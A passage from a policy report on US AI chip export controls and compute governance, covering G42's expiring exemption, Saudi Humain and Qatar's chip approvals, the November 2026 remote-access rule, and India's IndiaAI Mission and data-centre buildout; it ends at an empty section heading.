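G42 and Core42 are due to lose their exemption on 6 April 2027. In the introduction to the July rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter that covers the Gulf, reported that export control experts had never seen such language and did not know how seriously to take it.

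The rule does not define "US company". G42 could easily incorporate in Delaware, but selling a majority of its shares would transfer control of a national champion. It might also put its most sensitive businesses under a separate American board.

The binding text makes the position less certain, because it provides only that the authorisation "shall automatically expire" unless BIS gives notice otherwise and does not mention G42 becoming American. On a strict reading, BIS would still have to extend the exemption or add G42 to the list of American companies, even if G42 had American owners.

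If G42 applies instead, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company. To be sure of an answer before the deadline, G42 would have to apply by about 2 March 2027. If refused, it could still seek ordinary licences, as it did in 2025.

Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), in Arabic, relayed a July report by the Wall Street Journal that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake but did not name the possible buyers. G42 later told EnterpriseAM that it already had American shareholders and partners and would not discuss specific corporate plans.

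EnterpriseAM suggests several motives for the clause. Washington may want a chance to withdraw if chips leak to China, or something to trade in talks about the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Or it may want a stake, since the Trump administration has already taken one in Intel. All of these could be true, but the first does not require G42 to become American, because an expiry date alone would let Washington withdraw.

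American ownership would hurt G42 commercially as well as politically. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa by promising that they will control their own data. American courts can order American companies to hand over data held abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's offer.

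The UAE has some bargaining power. Microsoft and Silver Lake want G42 to keep its chips, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two governments therefore seem more likely to extend the exemption or agree on a partial American stake than to force a break over the issue.

If Washington did get control of G42, the UAE's choice to join or undercut compute limits would matter less. The country's largest AI company would be directly subject to American law, so a future American limit on training could apply to it without any decision by the Emirati government. The government could still build its own clusters.

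### Diversion, money and drones

#### Could the chips reach China?

G42's GB300s are a poor target for smugglers, even though the UAE is a large trading hub and BIS acknowledges that smugglers might try to exploit its ports and airports. Nvidia usually sells these chips in racks of 72, so 35,000 of them would fill fewer than 500 racks in known buildings. Inspectors could count the racks in a few days, and location checks would reveal a missing one sooner.

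The greater risk is remote access, because a Chinese developer can use the chips without owning them. The November rule covers large customers, but a data centre can still rent smaller clusters to Chinese companies without a licence. The data centre also has to detect front companies, which depends on accurate ownership records in several countries, and G42 has a commercial reason not to check customers closely.

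Trained models are another way China could benefit from the chips, now that the control on model weights has gone. The security terms protect the chips but do not cover the models trained on them. Emirati institutes have published open models such as Falcon, and if a developer in Abu Dhabi published a powerful model, people in China could download it legally.

Congress may turn some of G42's voluntary promises into law. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a Chip Security Act that would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A version is also in the Senate's annual defence bill.

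#### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The parties signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and the campus deal followed in May.

In a second transaction, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used USD1, a cryptocurrency that World Liberty issues and ties to the dollar, for its $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. In the July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to export chips and servers to the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

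None of this proves that the payments bought the chips. The United States also had strategic reasons to favour the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the July decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. G42 also began removing Chinese equipment under Joe Biden, more than a year before the reported stake.

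The suspicion that money influenced the deal still does damage, because a later administration that believed it would find the deal easier to reverse. Other governments are watching what earns better treatment. Malaysia had to accept new licence requirements in November because of smuggling, and a minister there might reasonably wonder whether tighter customs checks or a large investment in the right company would help more. A treaty that relied on American licensing would raise the same doubt.

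#### The strikes of March 2026

During the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Services failed for customers across the region. A 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE is also within range of Iranian weapons, and it is large and immobile.

This gives Washington a reason to keep its most important training runs in the United States, where the Diffusion Rule would have kept most of them. It also makes American protection more valuable to the UAE, which increases the pressure on the UAE to accept American terms.

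War would also complicate any system that counts chips. An operator who has to move chips out of a burning building cannot give the two weeks' notice that MIRI's draft requires. After a strike, inspectors would have to work out which chips the attack had destroyed, which the owner had moved to safety and whether any were missing. A treaty that included Gulf data centres would need emergency rules for this, or a government could use an attack as cover for removing chips from the register.

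### Turning limits on China into limits on training

The American terms already provide much of the information a compute treaty would require. They identify the sites, the chips and the customers, and G42's logs should show who used the machines and when. But the published terms do not limit how much compute anyone may use for training, so an approved Emirati customer could use all 35,000 GB300s for a run of 10^26 FLOP without breaking them.

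Adding a limit would be fairly simple for small customers. At full speed, a GB300 performs about 1.4 × 10^19 operations an hour, so reaching MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes at least 73,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips running constantly for a month. A customer billed for fewer chip-hours than that cannot have crossed the threshold on G42's machines. Inspectors could clear most customers from the invoices and look closely only at the rest.

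Larger customers are harder to check. A company might use millions of chip-hours to run a popular chatbot without training anything, and from billing records alone an inspector could not tell it from a developer training a banned model. The inspector would need to examine the software or the pattern of traffic between chips, which few customers would welcome. BIS currently handles a similar problem, in its exemption for recommender systems, by asking for a declaration. That may be adequate when the penalty for a false declaration is the loss of future chips, but it is weak protection against a training run that its opponents consider catastrophic.

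The existing limit on Chinese customers restricts how many chips a customer can use at one time, but not the total computation those chips perform. A customer just under the limit could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. To keep a customer below 10^24 FLOP for a whole year, the limit would have to be much lower, at about 80 H100-equivalents, or 21 GB300s. It would also have to apply to customers of every nationality, including Emiratis.

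International verification would conflict with these security terms. G42 got its chips by removing Chinese equipment and investments and by screening the people who enter its sites. MIRI's draft would send Chinese inspectors into the same sites, so Washington would have to waive its own security rules. Washington and Beijing might both accept inspectors from a neutral agency, or automatic meters that report only a customer's total FLOP, but the meters are years from being ready.

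The UAE might object less to a ban on very large training runs than its ambitions suggest. G42's main business is serving models to the region, which the ban would not affect. If the ban also applied to American and Chinese companies, G42 would lose little ground to its competitors. The UAE's own developers would suffer more, since they could no longer try to build a frontier model, and the government might resent a limit that preserved the American and Chinese lead.

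Washington's easiest opportunity to seek a training limit is in April 2027, when it could make one a condition of renewing G42's exemption. But under the 2025 plan, four-fifths of the campus's chips go to American companies, whose exemptions do not expire and which face no such limit at home. The Emirati armed forces can also buy the same chips without a licence, under an exemption that does not expire.

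## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: the same bargain on different terms

In exchange for chips, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have offered Washington roughly what the UAE did: investment in the United States and some distance from China. Neither has the UAE's place among America's close partners. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia won approval for one state-backed company to receive chips, but its plans would take many times more chips than were approved. Qatar waited a year longer and was promised far more chips, two-thirds of them for data centres that American companies will run.

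### Humain's plans and its licence

The Saudi company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Six months after its launch in 2025, it had announced deals with Amazon Web Services, AMD and Cisco, and a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Humain has also claimed that it will install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. In November 2025 the United States authorised the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, less than 6 per cent of that number. Humain wants more than six gigawatts of data centres by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (November 2026).

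A licence permits a sale but does not show that the chips arrived, and BIS does not publish deliveries. A company's planned power capacity is a better guide to what it is building. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so each chip needs about two kilowatts once cooling is included. This is less than the earlier ratio of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent would suggest, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The table uses two kilowatts per chip to put Humain's figures on one scale.

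| Humain's figure | GB300s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised in November 2025 | 35,000 | 70 MW |
| Nvidia project announced in October 2026 | about 42,000 | 84 MW |
| Planned data centre for xAI | about 250,000 | 500 MW |
| Claimed over three years | 600,000 | 1.2 GW |
| Target for 2034 | about 3 million | 6 GW |

The October 2026 project is only slightly larger than the authorisation of a year earlier. The 2034 target would need chips with about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips in the world today. Announcing a target requires no licence, and a large one helps to attract investors. But the 35,000 chips are significant by themselves, since Humain could use them to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about three weeks, as G42 could with the same number.

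#### Chinese suppliers

Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. People familiar with the wider agreement between the two governments said it included terms against diversion, but would not describe the conditions on the chips. Some security officials in the Trump administration still worried that China's military could benefit from Gulf computing power.

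Humain, a new company, gave up less by making its promise than G42 did through its concessions. G42 had to remove equipment it was using and sell shares it owned. Humain's promise also covers only its own purchases, so it does not affect the cloud region Huawei opened in Riyadh in 2023 or the joint venture between Alibaba's cloud business and STC, the state-controlled telecoms company.

#### Licensing after the UAE's promotion

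The July 2026 rule raised the status of the UAE alone. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the lists the UAE left included Country Group D:4. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were also in D:4, and the November rule restored the chip licence requirement for that group, according to Morrison Foerster.

Holland & Knight describe two exceptions, one for preapproved buyers in the UAE and one for American companies in the five newly added countries. Neither covers Saudi Arabia or Qatar. So xAI can install chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but would need approval for its Saudi data centre unless BIS made a separate exemption. This gives Washington a say at each stage of Humain's growth. If every approval were the size of the 2025 one, Humain would need about 85 more to fill six gigawatts.

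### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out the largest Gulf approval with a published total. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's term for AI under an executive order.) Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state's AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar "operated by U.S. companies".

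The conditions cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". Commerce published no audit schedule or penalties and did not mention China. As with G42, outsiders can see which subjects the terms cover but not what they require.

Commerce did not name the chips either, which matters because a GB300 does almost four times the work of an H100. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 300,000 H100s would cost around $9 billion. Commerce put the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which suggests newer chips, though its figure may include servers and networking. If all 300,000 were GB300s, Qatar would receive about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly 7 per cent of the world's current stock. QAI's share could then finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

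The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) described the 200,000 chips as going to data centres that American companies own. Commerce wrote "operated", which is a weaker condition because a Qatari fund could own the building and the servers and pay an American company to run them. When the contract ended, Qatar could hire someone else and keep the chips, if its export terms allowed that.

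The newspaper also compared Qatar's 300,000 with the 35,000 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE each received in 2025. This makes Qatar look more favoured than it is, because its figure covers two years and includes American operators, while the earlier figures covered only Humain and G42. The closer comparison is between QAI's 100,000 and Humain's 35,000.

In return, Qatar signed a memorandum on critical minerals and an "AI acceleration partnership" that promises reciprocal investment, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. The Qatari state news agency reported no sums, project sites or timetables for either.

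### The three Gulf states compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the state-backed company | G42: 35,000 GB300s in 2025, no numerical limit since July 2026 | Humain: 35,000 GB300s in 2025 | QAI: up to 100,000 advanced chips |
| Share for American companies | Four-fifths under the 2025 campus plan | No share announced with the 2025 approval | Two-thirds |
| Security terms made public | Security and reporting duties; G42's own secured sites | Security and reporting duties | Physical and remote access, customer checks, BIS monitoring |
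| Expiry | 6 April 2027 for G42; none for American companies | None announced | Approvals run through 2028 |
| Investment | $1.4 trillion pledged | $1 trillion, raised from $600 billion | Partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment |
| Alignment against Iran | BIS cited help in the 2026 war | Not publicly tied to the chips | Commerce cited long security cooperation, but not Iran |
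| Distance from China | G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese shares | Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment | No specific promise in Commerce's statement |

The investment row is the least reliable. Qatar's $1.2 trillion is more than five times its annual economic output, so the country could not invest close to that much in the United States within a few years. The pledges also do not predict the number of chips, since Saudi Arabia promised almost as much as Qatar but got about a third as many chips for its state company.

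All three states have also offered to help the United States depend less on China for minerals. Saudi Arabia's state mining company, Maaden, is planning a rare-earth refinery with the Pentagon and the American firm MP Materials, according to The National's *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework* (2026). Qatar's wealth fund has put $180 million into the mining investor TechMet and $500 million into Ivanhoe Mines. These sums are small next to the headline pledges, but the fund has actually committed them.

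Both Gulf states with a published plan for several hundred thousand chips agreed that American companies would get most of them. Washington seems willing to let a Gulf state host a great deal of computing power as long as the state itself controls only a minority of it.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The rule on remote access took effect four days before the Qatar announcement and applies to every buyer in the table. It responds to a gap left in October 2023, when BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but did not spell out whether renting access to them counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in South-East Asian countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers remotely.

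BIS now has two controls on such rentals:

- The new one is the limit of about 750 H100-equivalents on use by companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The wording suggests that it applies to all such customers together.
- The older one, as BIS now reads it, requires a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, however small the data centre is. Holland & Knight report that BIS claims this was always the law and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

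For example, if QAI put 100,000 GB300s in one data centre, all its Chinese, Russian and other restricted customers together could use about 200 of them, or 0.2 per cent, without a licence. A data centre with only 300 H100s would be far below the new limit, but renting 200 of them to one Chinese company would break the older rule.

#### Duties of the operator

The supplier must warn the buyer that the buyer will need American permission if it later serves restricted customers above the limit, according to The National Law Review. An operator cannot avoid this by buying foreign-made servers, because the control applies to American chips inside other equipment, whatever share of its value they represent.

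BIS will judge licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, so a Gulf operator could apply to serve a particular Chinese company. The restricted group also includes countries that matter in the region, such as Iran and Iraq.

#### Duties of the tenant

A tenant has to disclose who owns and controls it, and the limit also takes its clients into account. It covers a Saudi start-up that trains a model for a Chinese company and, according to Holland & Knight, one that only supplies such a company with a finished model. It is unclear whether the limit also covers a developer who publishes a model, since that supplies it to everyone.

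#### The position of the host government

The rule imposes no direct duty on Saudi Arabia or Qatar, but their laws affect whether it works. If either banned operators from sending customer records abroad, exporters could not complete their checks and would have to stop shipping.

Two of the penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, new licence requirements and a lower export status, would worry the UAE more than Saudi Arabia or Qatar, which already need licences. The more serious threat to those two countries is that BIS would refuse to license their next shipment.

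The rule may still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the text, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### The threat to tax American companies that build abroad

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. The National reported no rate, start date or legal basis. Three days later Commerce reserved 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar.

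The two policies conflict. A tax would make those data centres more expensive, along with xAI's Saudi project and the American part of the Abu Dhabi campus. An American company might respond by building at home. It might also rent space in a building that Humain or QAI had paid for, if the tax covered construction but not rent. Gulf states would then control a larger share of the region's data centres, the opposite of the Qatar deal's purpose.

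Ammar Alali runs Strataphy, a Saudi company that cools data centres and competes with American suppliers. He told the newspaper that restrictions on those suppliers would be "fantastic news", though he does not expect any. But tighter chip controls would hurt his business, because his customers might have to use chips that need colder water. The saving he offers on cooling costs could then fall from 65 per cent to about 50.

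The threat could be a bargaining move, and the Qatar approval suggests that Commerce is not acting on it yet. But a company planning to spend billions over several years has to consider that the president may mean it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are likely to press for closer scrutiny of chip exports.

### Who depends on whom

Washington's strongest means of pressure is the supply of new chips. Neither Gulf state can make them, and the November rule makes it harder to order their own designs from a foreign factory. Holland & Knight note that chip designers can qualify as "authorized" only if they are based in Taiwan or in certain groups of partner countries, including A:5. An Emirati designer could therefore be eligible, but a Saudi or Qatari one could not.

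The controls also cover the software and technology associated with the chips. If the United States cut a country off, its operators could lose updates and technical support, and would have no legal source of replacement parts. If QAI had 100,000 GB300s and 10 per cent failed in the first year without repair, the remaining 90,000 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in eight and a half days instead of under eight. Cutting off repairs would eventually ruin a Gulf state's AI business, but it would not stop a training run the state had already decided on.

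The Gulf states offer electricity, land and money, which American developers need in large amounts. A 500-megawatt site matters to xAI, and delays at home are expensive. The money also wins the Gulf support in Washington. According to The National, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that his company receives about 40 per cent of the capital spending of the biggest cloud companies and about 80 per cent of that of other AI infrastructure operators. If the second figure holds for Humain and QAI, Nvidia will receive most of what they spend on building, which gives it a reason to lobby for their licences. Huang spent much of 2025 lobbying for looser controls.

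This balance shifts once the chips are installed. Economists who study foreign investment call this an "obsolescing bargain", in which the investor loses bargaining power once it has built something it cannot take home, such as a mine or an oil well. Saudi Arabia and Qatar both took over their foreign-run oil industries during the 1970s, though Saudi Arabia did not complete the process until 1980. Chips are less valuable to seize than oil wells, because they become obsolete within a few years and only a foreign supplier can replace them. A Gulf government that seized a data centre would gain a short period of unrestricted computing but lose its future supply of chips.

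### Whether American-run data centres extend a compute regime

One argument is that American operators would extend an American compute limit to Qatar, because American companies have to obey American law in Doha as well as in Virginia. If Congress banned training runs above a threshold, Washington could order the operator to stop one, demand its records and prosecute its managers without Qatar's consent. The operator also knows its tenants and controls the software that assigns chips to them. On this view, an American limit would cover each chip that goes to an American company instead of QAI.

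That argument assumes that the American company displaces a local one. If American companies would otherwise have built in the United States, moving the chips to Qatar only adds risk. The Diffusion Rule would have limited this by capping the share of a company's computing power in any one country at 7 per cent. Based on their holdings at the end of 2025, the five largest American owners could together have placed about 850,000 H100-equivalents in Qatar. The new deal allows American operators about 760,000, if the chips are GB300s, but sets no limit for each company, so a single company could take the whole amount. The total is not extreme, because the owners' holdings will have grown by 2028 and the old cap would have allowed more chips as they grew.

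The opposing case is that another state would physically control the chips. Qatari police guard the roads to the building, and Qatari law governs who may enter it. A seizure is unlikely while Qatar relies on the United States for defence and hosts the largest American air base in the region. If one happened, the new operators would need time to reset the machines and find staff, but 200,000 GB300s could then finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. The published terms do not require the American operator to disable the chips before losing control of them.

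The first case is stronger under the current American rules, which are meant to keep computing power from China, because American operators have a lot to lose from breaking them and everyone would notice a seizure. But an American company is as free to train a very large model in Doha as it is at home, so its presence there won't limit training until Washington adopts a limit.

Under a treaty with China, inspectors would need to enter the buildings, and only Qatar could admit them. If the treaty counted chips by territory and Qatar had not signed, no country would declare the chips in these data centres. If it counted them by operator, the United States would have to declare the 200,000 chips and answer for them, even though it could not guarantee inspectors access.

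Counting by operator would still leave out QAI. If Qatar had not signed, Washington could refuse to approve more chips for QAI, but the company would keep those it already had.

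## India: a national compute programme and a record of refusing unequal treaties

India can buy American AI chips without a licence, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar cannot and the UAE can do so only through named buyers. India therefore has less reason than the Gulf states to accept foreign conditions on its data centres. It has also resisted international limits before. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and forty years later it still got access to foreign reactors and uranium, on terms that left its weapons programme alone.

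### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme that gives Indian developers cheap computing power and supports Indian AI models. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion), or $1.14 billion according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA* (in Russian). Computing power gets 44 per cent of the budget and foundation models get 19 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. A line called "Safe & Trusted AI" gets 0.2 per cent.

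The government has been slow to spend the programme's budget. It spent ₹19 crore in the first financial year, cut its second-year budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and allocated ₹1,000 crore for the third year, which ends in March 2027. Together, these three years account for less than 18 per cent of the five-year total.

Private companies own the chips and bid to supply computing time on them, and the government pays about 40 per cent of the price for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged about ₹115 per chip per hour, and about ₹140 for an Nvidia H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about ₹65 ($0.72). The world market rate is $2.50 to $3, according to the IT minister's figures in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost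 Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

By June 2026 the Mission counted more than 45,000 chips, up from 34,000 in May 2025. The most detailed published figures cover the first bidding round of 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the similar H200s. The rest of the pool includes AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google chips, some slower than an H100 and some faster. If the chips performed like H100s on average, the whole pool would be about 0.26 per cent of the world's AI compute.

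Some of these chips may not have been running when the government counted them. The investment bank Avendus Capital described 38,000 chips as "committed" and expected providers to deploy 22,000 of them soon, according to a May summary of its report (Goel, *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs*). Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, had said in February that India should have about 100,000 by the end of the year (The Indian Express, *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*). The latest bidding round, in October, was for only 10,000 more, so the Mission will probably miss that target by a wide margin.

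The government has also ordered a machine of its own for a state data centre in Delhi. It has a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second), equivalent to about 1,100 H100s at the number format developers usually use for training. This is small, but at 40 per cent utilisation the machine could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed ban, in 26 days.

### What Indian developers have trained

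The government had selected 20 projects to build Indian foundation models by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The developers keep the intellectual property. Finished models include two from Sarvam AI, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a group of multilingual models from BharatGen. Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the Mumbai data-centre company Yotta, told CNBC that most models launched at the February summit were trained at Yotta on Nvidia chips. In the interview, which Vietnam Star carried, he also said Yotta owned 60 to 70 per cent of India's GPU capacity.

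Official announcements rarely include the FLOP a model took to train. For a model whose size and training data are public, there is a standard estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

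EKA-1, which the Bengaluru company Soket AI released under the Mission in November 2026, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 26 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^12, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than MIRI's draft would allow anyone to use. The figure would be lower if EKA-1 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token.

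A run of this size takes about 810,000 H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which would cost less than $600,000 at the subsidised price. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters and, if trained on the same number of tokens, would have taken at most 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A ban at MIRI's level would rule out the kind of project the Indian government funds, while all of these models would fall well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Indian officials could reasonably see the lower limit as an attack on the country's whole AI programme, even if they thought the higher one harmless.

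### Idle chips and foreign customers

Most of the subsidised pool appears to be little used. In August the minister of state for electronics and IT, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house of parliament that the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects. Running 45,000 chips continuously would use that up in less than nine days. The figure may leave out compute for the foundation models, which Prasada listed separately. Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of the Mission's chips sit unused.

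Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, finds the same weakness across Indian data centres. Large Indian IT companies prefer global clouds, few start-ups train models, and most AI products Indians use are foreign and run abroad.

The government responded in the October round by agreeing to buy five years of time on the new chips in advance and hand it out as people apply, which moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state. It is also likely to encourage the companies to rent their chips to customers worldwide at commercial prices. A senior official told Business Standard that the industry had asked for this so that providers could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up.

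India could become a haven for banned training runs without meaning to. Yotta is building its cloud service on more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the type used in the GB300. Together they have about as much computing power as 76,000 H100s, and could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 38 days if Yotta linked them all. If the United States and China banned such runs and India had not joined the ban, a foreign developer could rent the chips from a company that needed the business.

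Chinese developers are the obvious customers, and Rhodium Group expected them to be keen to rent India's spare capacity as long as American rules allowed remote access. Three weeks later, the November rule closed most of that gap. Without a licence, Chinese and other restricted customers of one data centre can now use only about 1 per cent of those chips. Unrestricted developers face no such limit.

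### Who controls the larger data centres

The Mission is far smaller than what private and foreign companies plan to build. Rhodium Group counts over $300 billion in investment commitments within a year. India's data centres of every kind had nearly 1.8 gigawatts of capacity by mid-2026, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Forecasts for 2030 range from about 5 gigawatts (Avendus) to 8 gigawatts (the investment bank Jefferies).

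| Computing power | Size | Who owns the chips | Who decides what they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government system in Delhi | 1.1 exaflops, on order | The state | The state |
| IndiaAI pool | Over 45,000 chips | 15 approved providers | The government for subsidised hours, the provider for the rest |
| Reliance campus, Jamnagar | 3 GW planned, first 120 MW due in late 2026 | Reliance or its tenants | Reliance or its tenants |
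| Google hub, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW planned, $15 billion | Google | Google and its cloud customers |
| Amazon sites, Mumbai and Hyderabad | $12.7 billion | Amazon | Amazon and its cloud customers |

Google's hub will cost about 13 times the Mission's whole five-year budget. If it held only GB300s, at two kilowatts each, it would have the computing power of 1.9 million H100s, about 42 times that of the government's pool. This is a rough estimate because Google uses many chips of its own design. Even the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar, a figure from the stock-market site Multibagg AI, could support five times the pool's computing power.

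American cloud companies account for most of the growth. Business Standard's *Eco Survey flags strain on grids, groundwater due to AI data centres* (2026) attributes almost 70 per cent of capacity to the largest cloud companies. When a cloud company rents space from an Indian landlord, the landlord supplies the building and electricity while the cloud company controls the software, prices and customers, as an opinion article in The Core points out.

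The government has invited this with its 2026 budget, which gave foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the rest of the world from Indian data centres. Singh said India wanted to become the "inferencing capital for the world", which means running finished models for users everywhere. The war in the Gulf has also helped. Gupta said enquiries about data centres of 200 to 500 megawatts had risen sharply since March, according to The Straits Times' *India's data centre boom is straining its power grid*.

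The announcements probably overstate what India will build. Avendus expects the country to have only 650,000 to 700,000 AI chips in five years, yet the Google and Reliance sites alone would have room for about two million. A typical project needs 30 to 40 approvals, and in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent of India's solar power went unused because the grid could not carry it. Local opposition may also grow, because state governments offered subsidies in the hope of creating jobs, and data centres create few.

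### Why India needs no licence for chips

India's freedom to buy chips comes from its nuclear diplomacy. American export rules put countries of concern on several lists, and India was on three of them until BIS removed it in January 2011. One was Country Group D:4, the missile-technology list, which still includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls*, BIS attributed the change to India's nonproliferation record and its promise to follow the standards of the international export-control groups.

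India rose further in August 2018, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) added it to Country Group A:5, which the UAE joined only in 2026. India earned this by joining three of the four international export-control groups. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021) still did not mark India under the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The November 2026 rule did not change India's position, because India is neither on the lists the rule covers nor among the five countries it added. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict* describes the UAE's promotion as putting the Emirates on a similar footing to India and South Korea.

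No American rule currently limits how many chips an Indian company may buy or what size of model it may train. But a Chinese-owned company in India still needs a licence, the limit on renting to Chinese customers covers Indian data centres, and Washington has blacklisted several Indian firms for supplying Russia.

The Diffusion Rule would have ended this by putting India in the middle group. India has not forgotten the rule, and it could face new restrictions. Myron Xie of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the Tribune, thinks Washington could extend its chip controls as models become more capable. Nvidia would then have to comply even if it lost business.

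India has no alternative supplier. Every chip designer that Business Standard names in the Mission's pool is American. The IT ministry has said that AI chips are "primarily manufactured in one country", and American companies run most of the cloud services that India uses.

Access to American models is another worry. When access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was restricted for non-Americans in June 2026, Business Today (2026) took it as a sign that Washington would treat models as it already treated chips. A company that builds its products on a foreign model can lose access to it overnight, even if it owns the hardware it runs on.

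### What the trade talks have promised

The United States and India have jointly published only one sentence on chips. In the *United States-India Joint Statement* (Ministry of Commerce and Industry, India, 2026), issued on 7 February, they agreed to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including AI chips and other data-centre goods. They also promised to cooperate on export controls, and India agreed to end import licensing rules that delay or limit American computer equipment. The statement contains no chip quota, security terms or guarantee of supply.

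The statement is also not yet a binding agreement. It was a framework for an interim trade deal, and either country may change its commitments if the other changes its tariffs. The US Supreme Court then struck down the emergency tariffs behind the negotiations, according to Financial Express' *India-US trade deal* (2026). On 18 November India's commerce secretary said the two sides were close to finishing but could sign only once Washington had a new tariff system in place (webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026)). The deal was still unsigned on 27 November, and the tariff changes had reopened talks (Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026)).

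The talks have also shown India how Washington uses economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States raised its extra duties on many Indian goods to 50 per cent and tied half of that to India's purchases of Russian oil. After that, India will expect Washington to bring up its chip supply in the next dispute, whatever the subject. Rhodium Group thinks India's alignment with the United States will depend partly on stable tariffs and reliable access to frontier models.

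### Chips made in India

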